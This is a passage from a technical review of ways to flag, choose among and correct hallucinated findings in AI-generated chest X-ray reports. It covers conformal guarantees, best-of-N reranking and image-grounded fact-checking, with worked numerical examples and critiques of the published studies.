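To set the threshold, Zhang and colleagues used 300 MIMIC-CXR exams and counted a sentence as correct only if the reference report fully entailed it. GPT-4 also made these judgments, which matched those of clinicians for 84% of 547 sentences. With a limit of 5%, the threshold was 6 for the model MedVersa and 4 for RaDialog. A MedVersa sentence supported by only five of the ten samples is therefore flagged.

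These are the results for MedVersa on 208 other exams:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 147 | 375 |
| Correct sentences | 54 | 852 |

RadFlag caught 28% of the hallucinated sentences, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. The 375 hallucinated sentences it missed made up 31% of the sentences it didn't flag. The guarantee doesn't limit these misses, so even a system that flagged nothing would meet it.

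RadFlag was also weakest on some of the most important findings. It caught 38% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences about tubes and other devices, but only 13% of those about the pleura, a category that includes effusion and pneumothorax. (The paper's totals show that two column headings in its breakdown by category are reversed.) A stricter limit of 2% raised the share of correct flags to 82% but lowered the share of hallucinations caught to 16%.

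Zhang and colleagues calculate RadFlag's 5% limit on false alarms as a share of all sentences, including hallucinated ones, although they describe it as a limit on the share of correct sentences that are flagged. For MedVersa, false alarms were 3.8% of all sentences, within the limit, but 6.0% of the correct ones. For RaDialog, the figures were 4.5% and 8.6%. Calibrating on correct sentences alone would give the limit that the paper describes.

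The formula for the threshold also contains two mistakes. For c calibration sentences with an average loss of L(λ), the paper multiplies the loss by (c + 1)/c. Angelopoulos and colleagues multiply it by c/(c + 1), as does *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026). The difference hardly matters here, because with about 2,000 calibration sentences both versions allow a loss of about 4.95%.

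The other mistake would matter if anyone followed it. The paper chooses the smallest λ that meets the limit, as in the original method, where a higher λ is more cautious. In RadFlag, a higher λ flags more sentences and causes more false alarms, so the smallest value is 0, which flags nothing. The correct rule chooses the largest:

λ = max { λ : c/(c + 1) × L(λ) + 1/(c + 1) ≤ α }

The reported thresholds of 6 and 4 suggest that the researchers did this in practice.

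RadFlag can also flag whole reports by counting their flagged sentences. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flagged sentences had an average of 4.2 hallucinations, compared with 1.9 in the 151 reports it accepted. For RaDialog, the averages were closer, at 3.6 and 2.7. Differences in report length may explain part of the gap. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover flagging whole reports, and accepted reports still need a full review, since even MedVersa's averaged 1.9 hallucinations.

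### Conformal Alignment and approved drafts

A hospital that wants to approve some drafts with little or no review needs a different limit, on the share of bad drafts among those it approves. Statisticians call the average of this share the false discovery rate. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) controls this rate in three steps.

They first train a simple model to predict whether a draft is good, using exams with reference reports. They then score a separate calibration set and the new drafts with that model. Finally, they calculate a p-value for each new draft, which is small if few bad drafts in the calibration set scored as high:

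p = (1 + number of bad calibration drafts with an equal or higher score) / (number of calibration drafts + 1)

Suppose there are 99 calibration drafts and five new ones, and the hospital will accept a false discovery rate of 20%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the new drafts by p-value and compares each one with a limit of 0.20 × rank / 5:

| New draft | Bad calibration drafts with an equal or higher score | p-value | Limit |
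|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| B | 8 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| C | 10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 24 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| E | 59 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The procedure finds the last draft whose p-value is within its limit, which is C, and approves C and every draft above it. It approves B even though B's p-value exceeds its own limit. The reasoning is that if all five drafts were bad, about 5 × 0.12 = 0.6 of them would have a p-value of 0.12 or less by chance, which is 20% of the three approved drafts.

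Gui and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-CXR with a small report generator that they built from a general image encoder and GPT-2. The generator wrote ten drafts per X-ray. Only the first could be approved, and a predictor used the similarity among all ten to estimate whether it was good. Over 500 runs, the average share of bad drafts among those approved stayed within the target. About 500 exams with reference reports were enough to train the predictor and set the threshold. The method approved a smaller share of the good drafts than of the good answers in a test on trivia questions, which the researchers attribute to the harder task and the generator's limited training.

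The weak point is the definition of a good draft. A draft passed if at least 12 of its 14 CheXbert labels matched those of the reference report, with each label counted as either positive or not. This standard is easy to meet because most labels are negative in most reports.

Suppose the reference reports an enlarged heart, an effusion and a pneumothorax, and the draft mentions only the enlarged heart. Two labels differ and 12 match, so the draft passes. If the patient has only a pneumothorax, a draft that calls the X-ray normal can also pass, because the only mismatches are "Pneumothorax" and "No Finding". The sample draft from the earlier sections misses the enlarged heart and adds an opacity, but it would pass because the other 12 labels match. The labels don't record which side the effusion is on.

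Even with a false discovery rate of 5% under this definition, the rate of dangerous drafts could therefore be much higher. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert can disagree with human judgment and suggest using human ratings instead. The procedure would work the same way with radiologists' ratings.

### Sets with at least one acceptable draft

In *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023), Quach, Fisch and colleagues present a method, often shortened to CLM, that keeps writing drafts until the set probably contains an acceptable one, without guaranteeing that any particular draft is good. It discards any new draft that is too similar to one already in the set or that the model gave too low a probability. CLM stops when a score for the whole set, such as the highest probability of any draft in it, reaches a threshold.

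This requires three thresholds, for similarity, quality and stopping. The program tries many combinations on the calibration exams and tests whether each one fails too often. A combination fails on an exam when the set has no acceptable draft. Suppose the failure limit is 30% and a combination fails on 22 of 100 calibration exams. If its true failure rate were 30%, it would have 22 or fewer failures only 4.8% of the time, so it passes a test at the 5% level. With 23 failures, the probability is 7.6% and it doesn't pass. The program has to be stricter when it tests many combinations, because one of them could pass by luck.

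The procedure guarantees, with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of calibration exams, that the failure rate on new exams is within the limit. This is more useful to a hospital with a single calibration set than a guarantee that holds only on average over many sets. However, it requires a safety margin, which can make the output sets larger or leave no combination of thresholds that passes.

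In the chest X-ray test, a draft was acceptable only if all 14 CheXbert labels matched the reference, which is much stricter than requiring 12 of 14. The method could generate up to 20 drafts. The average failure rate over 100 trials stayed within the limit.

Quach and colleagues also used the method to pick out individual sentences likely to be correct. They counted a sentence as correct if its ROUGE-L score against any sentence in the reference was at least 0.4. This is a poor test of truth, because "There is no pneumothorax" scores 0.75 against its opposite, "There is a pneumothorax".

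*Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (Kladny, Schölkopf and Muehlebach, 2024) introduces SCOPE-Gen, a method meant to reduce the number of drafts that experts must judge during calibration. It generates a set of drafts and then applies two filters. One keeps drafts that differ from each other, and the other keeps those with the highest quality scores. Each of the three steps has its own threshold and calibration exams. If the first step produces an acceptable draft for 90% of exams, and each filter preserves one 90% of the time, the final set contains one for about 73% of exams (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

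With SCOPE-Gen, an expert can stop judging the drafts for a calibration exam after finding the first acceptable one. CLM needs a judgment on every draft. The table compares the methods on MIMIC-CXR with 600 calibration exams and a target of 70%:

| | CLM | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judged per calibration exam | 20 | 4.2 |
| Drafts in the final set | 14.4 | 7.4 |
| Calibrations that failed | 24% | 20% |

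For 600 exams, that is about 2,500 judgments instead of 12,000. Limiting CLM to ten drafts per exam halved the number of judgments, but then 82% of calibrations failed. A calibration fails when no threshold can meet the target, for example because too many exams have no acceptable draft.

Even with SCOPE-Gen, a radiologist would have to read about seven drafts, knowing that for up to 30% of patients none is acceptable. Writing the report from scratch might well be faster. Software judged all the drafts in this test, again using CheXbert labels, and Kladny and colleagues left tests with human experts to future work.

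### When radiologists judged the drafts

In the CLARITY study, Kontogeorgis and colleagues ran such a test by applying CLM and the generation step of SCOPE-Gen to MedGemma's ten drafts per exam, using radiologists' judgments of which drafts were admissible. They tested each method with two stopping scores, one based on the number of drafts and the other on the best draft's score.

One experiment used CheXbert to set the thresholds on 196 exams, then used the radiologists' judgments to check the resulting sets on 97 others. During calibration, a draft counted as acceptable if its CheXbert F1 was at least 0.4, because too few drafts matched the reference on every label to require a full match. Coverage is the share of exams whose set contained an acceptable draft.

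| Target | Method | Drafts in the set | Coverage according to radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen | 4.7–5.0 | 67–68% |
| 70% | CLM | 9.6–9.9 | 75–76% |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen | 2.0–2.2 | 53–54% |
| 55% | CLM | 8.1–10.0 | 67–77% |

SCOPE-Gen fell slightly short of both targets. With 97 exams, a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be chance, so this result alone doesn't show that the change of criterion caused the shortfall. CLM met the targets, but only by returning nearly every draft. In one version it returned all ten of MedGemma's drafts for every exam, and only 77% of exams had an admissible draft among them. No method of choosing among the drafts could have helped with the other 23%.

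The F1 cutoff of 0.4 was also a choice. When it was raised to 0.5, CLM could no longer be calibrated for the 70% target, and at 0.6 neither method could.

In another experiment, the researchers used the radiologists' judgments for both calibration and testing. They split the 97 exams at random 100 times, with 77 for calibration and 20 for testing each time. The averages below include only the runs in which calibration succeeded.

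| Target | Method and stopping score | Drafts in the set | Coverage | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, number of drafts | 8.6 | 73% | 100 |
| 70% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 5.5 | 62% | 31 |
| 70% | CLM, number of drafts | 8.9 | 64% | 6 |
| 70% | CLM, best score | 8.0 | 65% | 3 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, number of drafts | 3.1 | 60% | 100 |
| 55% | SCOPE-Gen, best score | 3.1 | 56% | 100 |
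| 55% | CLM, number of drafts | 7.8 | 72% | 48 |
| 55% | CLM, best score | 7.8 | 70% | 55 |

For the 70% target, CLM calibration failed in at least 94 of 100 runs, probably because even returning all ten drafts fails for about 23% of exams. That leaves little room below the 30% limit once CLM adds its safety margin. The few successful runs are also unrepresentative, because calibration is more likely to succeed when the easier exams happen to land in the calibration set, leaving harder ones for testing. This may explain why coverage in those runs was well below 70%.

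Drafts for the same exam tend to be good or bad together, so generating more of them helps less than it would if they were independent. Overall, 39.4% of drafts were admissible. If drafts were independent, three would include an admissible one for 1 − 0.606³ = 78% of exams, but sets of about three drafts did so for only 56% to 60%.

### ConfLVLM and single claims

*Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents ConfLVLM, a method that edits a single draft instead of returning several. A language model splits the draft into separate claims. ConfLVLM then scores how well each claim fits the image, removes those with low scores and merges the rest into a report.

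For chest X-rays, GPT-4o compared each claim with the reference report to find errors. A claim that contradicted the reference received three error points. A claim that the reference neither supported nor contradicted received two points if it was implausible and one if it was plausible. The user sets a tolerance for the total points in a report and a limit on how often reports may exceed it.

The sample draft shows how this works, with invented scores for how well each claim fits the image:

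| Claim | Error points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| There is no pneumothorax. | 0 | 0.8 |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | 3 | 0.6 |
| The heart is normal in size. | 3 | 0.5 |
| The right basal opacity has improved. | 1 | 0.3 |

ConfLVLM keeps only claims that score above the threshold. With a tolerance of zero, this draft needs a threshold of 0.6, which leaves only the statement about pneumothorax. With a tolerance of three, a threshold of 0.5 is enough, and the statement that puts the effusion on the wrong side stays in. The program finds the threshold each calibration exam needs and sorts the results. With 400 exams and a limit of 10%, it uses the 361st value as the threshold for new drafts.

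Li and colleagues tested three report generators on 500 MIMIC-CXR images, each from a different patient. The share of reports within the tolerance closely matched the target for all three. BiomedCLIP is a small model that scores how well a medical image and a text match. For MAIRA-2's reports, using BiomedCLIP's scores required fewer deletions than using MAIRA-2's own token probabilities.

The method often had to delete the entire report. Raising the tolerance from zero to three error points cut the share of empty MAIRA-2 reports by more than half, but a report that contradicted the reference outright could then still pass. The median unfiltered report had seven error points, the same as the sample draft.

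ConfLVLM doesn't penalize omissions, whether the generator missed a finding or the filter removed a true one. An empty report contains no errors, so it always counts as a success. In the study's test on everyday photos, filtering reduced the share of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions with an error from 49% to 10%. But the reported F1 of 0.10 for detecting wrong claims implies that only about one in twenty deleted claims was wrong.

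### What the guarantees cover

A conformal guarantee ensures that a certain share of drafts will meet the criterion used in calibration, so it is only as useful as that criterion. If a draft is acceptable when 12 labels match, one that misses a pneumothorax can still qualify. More calibration data can't fix this, because it only makes the threshold more accurate for the same criterion.

The best remedy is to have radiologists judge the calibration drafts against the images. SCOPE-Gen reduces the number of judgments needed, and Conformal Alignment needs only one per exam. Even then, the guarantee depends on the judgments of those radiologists.

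The guarantees are also averages over all patients. Suppose a system approves 1,000 drafts with a false discovery rate of 5%, and 40 of the drafts are for patients with a pneumothorax. All 40 could be wrong without exceeding the 50 errors allowed. Li and colleagues note that some medical uses may need separate guarantees for different groups of patients. A hospital could calibrate separately for each group, but it would need enough exams from each, and it can't group patients by a finding such as pneumothorax before someone has read the X-ray.

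### A new hospital or scanner

A guarantee can fail when a system moves to another hospital, because the new exams are no longer exchangeable with the calibration exams. Suppose the system approves drafts that score above 0.6 because 10% of such drafts were bad at the first hospital. The second hospital has sicker patients and uses more portable scanners, which produce less clear images. If the generator makes more mistakes there but its scores stay just as high, 25% of the approved drafts could be bad, and no one could tell from the scores alone.

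A new scanner, a different patient mix or an update to the report generator can have the same effect within one hospital. Radiologists' writing habits also matter if the criterion depends on reference reports, because those habits affect how many true statements the reference supports.

Nobody knows how large these effects are for the methods described here, because all six studies calibrated and tested on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Randomly splitting one hospital's data makes the exams roughly exchangeable by design, so close agreement with the target is expected in theory and isn't evidence that the target would hold elsewhere.

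The simplest solution, as with corrected confidence scores, is to recalibrate with local exams. Results from Gui and colleagues suggest that a few hundred could be enough, although a generator that produces few good drafts might need more. Li and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set regularly or giving older exams less weight to handle gradual changes, and adding software that detects unusual images to handle larger ones. A hospital should also have radiologists fully review a random sample of approved drafts, since a rise in errors in that sample would show that the threshold needs to be reset.

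## Choosing the best of several drafts

A threshold can only accept or reject a draft. Reranking, or best-of-N selection, uses scores to compare several drafts for the same exam:

1. The generator writes N drafts, at a temperature high enough for them to differ.
2. A program scores each draft.
3. The system keeps the draft with the highest score and discards the others.

Reranking gives the radiologist one draft instead of a set to choose from, and the draft comes with no statistical guarantee. The generator stays the same, so any improvement depends on the scorer.

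A scorer can be a verifier, which estimates how likely each sentence is to be correct. It can also measure how similar a draft is to the other drafts for that exam (agreement) or to reports that radiologists wrote for other patients. An early radiology example, *FactReranker* (2023), worked only with text. It predicted the facts in the radiologist's own summary of a report, then chose the one of ten candidate summaries that matched them best.

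### Four drafts and three different choices

Suppose a patient with heart failure has an enlarged heart, a small right pleural effusion and no pneumothorax. The generator writes four drafts, all of which correctly report no pneumothorax. The verifier scores and distances are invented for this example. A draft's agreement score is the share of the three statements (heart, effusion and pneumothorax) on which it matches another draft, averaged over the other three drafts.

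| Draft | Heart | Effusion | Average verifier score | Agreement | Distance to the nearest real report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | None | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| B | Enlarged | Small, left | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| C | Enlarged | Small, right | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| D | Enlarged | None | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

The verifier selects C, the only correct draft. But if it reads only text, it would also select C for a patient with the same drafts and a left effusion.

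Selecting by agreement gives D, which misses the effusion even though half of the drafts report one. B and C place the effusion on different sides, so only one draft supports each version, while two drafts report no effusion. Selecting by closeness to real reports gives A, because many real reports describe a normal chest X-ray in almost the same words. A is wrong about both the heart and the effusion.

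### The best of 128 drafts

Thomas and colleagues tested their sentence verifier, the process reward model, on 128 MAIRA-2 drafts for each exam in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Their simplest selection rule kept the draft with the highest average sentence score. The selected drafts had a CheXbert F1 of 0.308, lower than the 0.329 for MAIRA-2's ordinary single drafts.

One likely reason is that leaving out a low-scoring sentence raises a draft's average. Suppose a draft contains "The heart is enlarged", with a score of 0.50, and "No pneumothorax", with 0.90. Its average is 0.70, but a draft with only the second sentence would get 0.90. The high sampling temperature may also have made the 128 drafts less accurate than MAIRA-2's default output.

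A second rule worked better:

1. CheXbert labels every draft, and drafts with identical labels form a group.
2. The program adds up the verifier scores in each group.
3. It chooses the group with the highest total.
4. Within that group, it keeps the draft with the highest score.

This raised CheXbert F1 to 0.357. The abstract reports a 7.4% improvement, but the paper doesn't identify the baseline. That figure implies a baseline of about 0.333, which is close to but not the same as the single-draft score. The single draft is the most useful baseline because it is what a hospital would get without reranking, and the gain over it is about 8.5%. The gain over the simple verifier rule is 16%, but that rule did worse than no reranking.

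Most of the improvement probably comes from voting on labels. Suppose 70 drafts share one set of labels and have an average verifier score of 0.60, while 40 drafts share another set and average 0.80. The totals are 42 and 32, so the larger group is chosen despite its lower average. A group half as large needs twice the average score to match the total. The verifier also chooses the final draft within the winning group, but this can't affect CheXbert F1 because all the drafts in a group have the same labels. Giving every draft a score of 1 would show what voting achieves alone, but Thomas and colleagues don't report that test.

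The grouping and the evaluation also use the same labeling model, CheXbert, so if it mislabels a common phrase, the error can affect both the vote and the final score. Voting on these labels also can't correct an effusion reported on the wrong side. BERTScore, which doesn't use the labels, rose only from 0.858 to 0.859. CheXbert F1 performed poorly in the CLARITY study, so its gain here is weak evidence that the selected drafts were safer.

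### Agreement among the drafts

Agreement requires no labeled errors and no reference report. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, give each draft its average similarity to the other N − 1 drafts:

Score of draft i = (1/(N − 1)) × Σⱼ similarity(draft i, draft j), for all j other than i

As in the GREEN-based uncertainty score described earlier, the other drafts stand in for the reference report. This is a form of minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which selects the output with the lowest expected loss. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that several other popular methods are special cases of MBR decoding, including self-consistency, which takes a vote among sampled answers.

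Clinical Consensus Selection (CCS) measures the similarity between drafts with an embedding model adapted to chest X-rays and their reports. At this stage, the model compares only the texts of the drafts and doesn't use the patient's X-ray, although the paper calls the measure "image-grounded". The table shows the results of choosing among eight drafts on MIMIC-CXR.

| Selection rule | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
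|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.201 |
| Self-certainty (based on token confidence) | 0.399 | 0.153 |
| Perplexity (highest average token probability) | 0.461 | 0.213 |
| CCS | 0.471 | 0.213 |

CCS beat random choice by about 6% on both CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1. It only slightly beat perplexity, which needs no extra model, on CheXbert F1 and essentially matched it on RadGraph F1. CCS also improved the clinical metrics for three other generators and on two other datasets.

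The similarity measure strongly affects which metric improves. When Zhang and colleagues used RadGraph F1 to measure agreement, the selected drafts scored 0.239 on it, well above the 0.213 for CCS. Most of the other metrics they tried also gave higher scores to drafts selected with that same metric. *From Sampled Evidence to Radiology Reports* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity measures across 13 generator configurations. On MIMIC-CXR, replacing CheXbert with RadGraph as the measure raised RadGraph F1 by an average of 0.043 but lowered macro-averaged CheXbert F1 by 0.022. A gain on the metric used for selection therefore needs support from a different metric.

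### Closeness to real reports

Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2026), in *SDR*, compare reports as unordered sets of sentences. SDR stands for set-distance rewards. A general-purpose text model converts each sentence to an embedding, and the distance between two sentences is (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. One way to combine these into a distance between reports is the Chamfer distance:

Chamfer distance = ½ × (average distance from each draft sentence to the nearest reference sentence + average distance from each reference sentence to the nearest draft sentence)

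Suppose a draft has two sentences, and their nearest matches in the reference are at distances of 0.02 and 0.10. The reference has a third sentence, about a finding the draft omits, and its nearest match in the draft is at 0.30. The nearest-match distances average 0.06 for the draft's sentences and 0.14 for the reference's, so the Chamfer distance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.14) = 0.10. The Hausdorff distance uses the worst match instead of the averages, so it is 0.30.

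These distances can serve as a training reward. For each section, the reward is 1 minus the distance between the draft and the patient's own reference report. The researchers added the rewards for the findings and impression, plus one point for the correct format, and trained three small models with group relative policy optimization. On MIMIC-CXR, average RadGraph F1 was 0.202 and CheXbert F1 was 0.495 after ordinary fine-tuning. The Hausdorff reward raised them to 0.219 and 0.515.

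The Chamfer reward did better on ReXGradient, another public chest X-ray collection, where it raised average RadGraph F1 from 0.234 to 0.254. But for the smallest model, it lowered RadGraph F1 from 0.247 to 0.224 even though it raised BERTScore from 0.339 to 0.367. Training can evidently bring sentences closer in embedding space without making the clinical details match better.

The program can also use the same distances to select drafts without training the generator. It compares each draft with 5,000 stored training reports instead of the patient's own reference report. It can score the draft by its distance to the nearest stored report, its average distance to the nearest few, or its average distance to all of them. This score measures how typical the draft is, because the stored reports describe other patients and the program doesn't look at the X-ray.

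The researchers generated five drafts for each of 1,000 test images. The general-purpose models in the first three rows had five sample reports in their prompts.

| Generator | RadGraph F1, random | RadGraph F1, SDR | CheXbert F1, random | CheXbert F1, SDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.124 | 0.164 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.196 | 0.690 | 0.713 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.155 | 0.229 | 0.711 | 0.726 |
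| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with the format reward only | 0.237 | 0.272 | 0.695 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained with the Chamfer reward | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.731 | 0.729 |

The gains for the first four generators are probably too high. Gulluk and colleagues tried more than a dozen combinations of distance and averaging method, and each SDR figure is the best result from any of them. Some combinations would score well by chance, and two figures in the same row may come from different combinations. A hospital would have to choose one combination before seeing the results.

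Choosing among drafts did not improve results for the model trained with the Chamfer reward. Its scores in the training experiment were the same to three decimal places across five random seeds, which suggests that its drafts hardly varied, leaving little to choose between.

### Using the patient's prior exam

A draft can look like a typical report but describe an unlikely change from the patient's previous exam. The same team addresses this in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports* (2026). A program converts the sentences of the prior report and each draft to embeddings, then represents the change between the two as a vector. In the simplest version, this vector is the draft's average embedding minus the prior report's. The program selects the draft whose vector is most similar to one of 22,745 vectors for real changes between consecutive reports, or to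 the nearest few.

The researchers tested this on 1,727 pairs of consecutive exams from ReXGradient, using two Gemini models and Mistral-Small, each with three prompts. Each model wrote five drafts per exam. The table shows averages over all nine model-prompt combinations and all eight versions of the method.

| Section and metric | Random choice | Transition-aware selection | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
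| Impression, RadGraph F1 | 0.057 | 0.063 | 11.3% |
| Impression, CheXbert F1 | 0.426 | 0.435 | 2.2% |
| Findings, RadGraph F1 | 0.101 | 0.105 | 3.9% |
| Findings, CheXbert F1 | 0.368 | 0.375 | 1.8% |

The larger gains on impressions make sense because impressions often summarize what has changed. But the absolute gains are small. The study also compares the method only with random choice, not with SDR selection, so it's unclear how much the prior report helped.

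Putting the prior report in the prompt worked much better than transition-aware selection. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it raised RadGraph F1 on the findings section from 0.070 to 0.128, while one version of the selection method without the prior report raised it only to 0.076. When the prompt already included the prior report, that version made almost no difference to the findings section for any of the three models.

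The method also can't determine which change happened to this patient, because it doesn't use the new X-ray. Effusions often grow and often clear up, so both "larger" and "resolved" would have close matches among the real changes.

### When the typical draft is wrong

Choosing the finding that most drafts agree on improves accuracy when drafts are usually right, but reduces it when they are usually wrong. Suppose nine drafts each have a 60% chance of correctly reporting an effusion. If the drafts were independent, the majority would be right 73% of the time. With a 40% chance each, the majority would be right only 27% of the time, so picking one draft at random would be better. Actual drafts aren't independent, and if they all contain the same error, no scorer can avoid it.

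Zhao and colleagues compared rules for choosing among 32 drafts that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL model generated for each image. The first CheXbert column gives the macro-averaged F1 for all 14 labels, and the second gives the micro-averaged F1 for the five common abnormalities.

| Method | MIMIC-CXR, CheXbert F1 (14 labels) | MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | IU-Xray, CheXbert F1 (5 labels) | IU-Xray, GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
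| Single draft, most probable token at each step | 0.353 | 0.487 | 0.073 | 0.573 |
| Agreement, shared words | 0.373 | 0.498 | 0 | 0.599 |
| Agreement, embeddings (CCS) | 0.388 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.602 |
| SDR | 0.348 | 0.469 | 0.040 | 0.626 |

On MIMIC-CXR, selecting drafts by agreement gave modest gains, while SDR did slightly worse than a single draft. On IU-Xray, the drafts selected by agreement didn't correctly report any of the five common abnormalities in any of the 446 test images. Their GREEN scores still rose, so a developer who checked only GREEN would think that reranking had helped. The generator was already poor at detecting these abnormalities in IU-Xray, and selecting by agreement removed the few it had found. GREEN probably rose because it counts routine normal findings as matches.

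Rare findings are especially likely to be lost, because a draft that mentions something the others omit agrees less with them. In an experiment on MIMIC-CXR, Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the 32 drafts reported each finding. For one Qwen2.5-VL model, accepting only findings reported by a majority (at least 17 drafts) gave an average recall of 33% and precision of 53%. Lowering the threshold to three drafts raised recall to 59% and macro-averaged F1 from 0.364 to 0.421, but reduced precision to 33%. A finding in just three drafts was therefore often worth checking, even though a majority vote would have discarded it.

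Choosing the draft closest to stored reports has the same bias. If few of the 5,000 reports describe a rare disease, a correct draft about it may be farther from all of them than a draft that wrongly calls the image normal.

### How much a perfect choice could gain

Researchers estimate the room for improvement with an oracle, which uses the reference report to select the best available draft. An oracle can't be used for a new patient, who has no reference report yet, but it lets researchers distinguish cases where the generator failed to produce a good draft from cases where the scorer failed to select one.

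Across the generators that Zhao and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR, an average of 63.8% of exams had at least one draft among 32 with no CheXbert label errors. On 51.3% of exams, their selection rule chose a draft when another had fewer label errors. Based on the radiologists' judgments in the CLARITY study, choosing randomly among ten drafts would have produced an admissible report for 39% of patients, compared with 77% for a perfect scorer.

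Generating more drafts raises this ceiling slowly. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), which studies personalized text generation, finds that the gain from an oracle grows roughly with √(ln N), where N is the number of drafts. By that formula, going from 8 drafts to 128, a 16-fold increase, would raise the best possible gain by only about 53%.

A larger N also makes it more likely that at least one bad draft will get a high score by mistake. If each draft has a 1% chance of being bad and scoring high, the chance of getting at least one such draft is about 8% with eight drafts and about 72% with 128. Researchers call this over-optimization of the scorer. It resembles reward hacking in training, except that the generator doesn't change.

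*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) shows the effect on nine datasets of personalized text, including news and product reviews. As N rose to 64, the oracle's choices kept improving, but the best reward model's choices leveled off or got worse. At N = 64, the reward model achieved between −5% and 23% of the oracle's gain, depending on the dataset. The radiology studies haven't shown such a decline. Scores on automatic metrics generally improved up to 16 drafts with CCS and up to 128 in the experiment by Thomas and colleagues, but these metrics can be wrong in the same ways as the scorer.

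Writing and scoring several drafts both add computation. Zhang and colleagues found that writing four drafts in a batch took about 1.4 times as long as writing one, eight took twice as long and 16 took three times as long. Scoring N drafts by their agreement with each other also requires N × (N − 1) / 2 comparisons, or 28 for eight drafts and 8,128 for 128. With GREEN, which takes about one second per comparison, scoring 128 drafts would take more than two hours. Comparing embeddings is much faster because the model processes each draft only once.

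Stopping weak drafts early can also save computation. In a test with SDR, Gulluk and colleagues discarded the lower-scoring half of the remaining drafts after each sentence until one was left. They calculated that this would save 42% to 60% of the generated tokens. With the Chamfer distance, early stopping gave an average CheXbert F1 of 0.667 across four generators, compared with 0.676 for choosing among complete drafts and 0.637 for choosing at random.

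None of these studies had radiologists compare reranked drafts with ordinary ones. In a useful test, radiologists would read both drafts for the same X-ray, without knowing which was reranked, and count the clinically significant errors in each. The test would need enough patients with rare findings to show whether reranking removes those findings from reports.

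## Checking a draft against the image and correcting it

If every draft for an exam contains the same false finding, reranking can't remove it. Post-hoc correction can, because it edits a finished draft instead of choosing among several. The usual steps are:

1. A program extracts each finding from the draft.
2. A separate model, the checker, tests the finding against the image.
3. A set of rules or a language model decides whether to keep, delete or rewrite the finding.
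4. A language model turns the remaining text into proper sentences.

The checker should be a different model from the generator. *RelCheck* (2026), a paper on correcting image descriptions in general, points out that a model criticizing its own output probably still has the visual weakness that caused the error. A checker that receives the X-ray at least has the information to tell a left effusion from a right one, which a text-only verifier lacks.

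### Training a checker on altered findings

A checker needs examples of true and false findings. In *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Machado-Reyes and colleagues (2025) made the false ones by altering findings from radiologists' reports. Their program reduces a sentence to a standard form, such as "yes, edema", and draws a box around the matching part of the X-ray. It then reverses the finding ("no edema"), moves the box elsewhere, or substitutes a different finding, such as a lung cyst. The main dataset comes from MIMIC-CXR and has about 1.6 million real pairs of images and findings and over 27 million altered ones.

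For each finding in a draft, the trained model predicts whether it is true and where it should be in the image. Its true-or-false predictions were 90% to 94% accurate on four datasets. High accuracy is easier to reach here because altered findings greatly outnumber real ones. If the test sets had the same mix as the full datasets, a checker that labeled every finding false would have been 73% to 92% accurate.

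The location results were weaker. The researchers scored each predicted box by dividing the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The average scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for MAIRA-2, which can also mark findings in an image.

### What the 0.997 concordance measures

The paper reports a concordance of 0.997 between two error scores for drafts, one calculated from the checker's predictions and the other from the correct findings and locations. Both scores combine false findings with wrong locations. For MAIRA-2 on one dataset, the average score was 0.619 using the checker's predictions and 0.633 using the correct findings and locations.

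There are 28 such pairs of averages, from seven report generators on four datasets, and these alone reproduce the 0.997. The figure therefore shows that the checker can estimate how error-prone a generator is on average, which is useful for comparing generators without reference reports. It doesn't show that the checker can identify which findings are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 findings are false and the checker flags 20, but only 10 of those are false. Its estimate of the error rate is exactly right, yet deleting the flagged findings would remove 10 true ones and leave 10 false ones.

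The score also ignores findings that the draft omits. The printed formula can't have produced the published scores. Its first term divides the number of findings judged true by that same number, which would keep every score between 0.25 and 0.50, but the published averages go up to 0.744.

### Turning a prediction into a correction

In *Anatomically-Grounded Fact Checking of Automated Chest X-ray Reports*, Mahmood, Reyes and colleagues (2024) deleted the words for each flagged finding and asked a language model to turn the rest into a well-formed sentence. This could leave filler such as "An abnormality was found". In a more worrying example, the checker flagged "no pneumothorax" as false in a list of absent findings, and the rewritten sentence ended by ruling out "other significant abnormalities". If the checker was right, the patient had a pneumothorax and the corrected report still ruled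 it out.

A later method, which Mahmood, Yan and Syeda-Mahmood describe in *Automatic Correction of Generative AI Reports using Fact-Checking Model-guided LLMs*, uses explicit rules:

| Checker's prediction | Correction |
|---|---|
| The finding and its location are right | None |
| The finding is right but the location is wrong | Delete the location |
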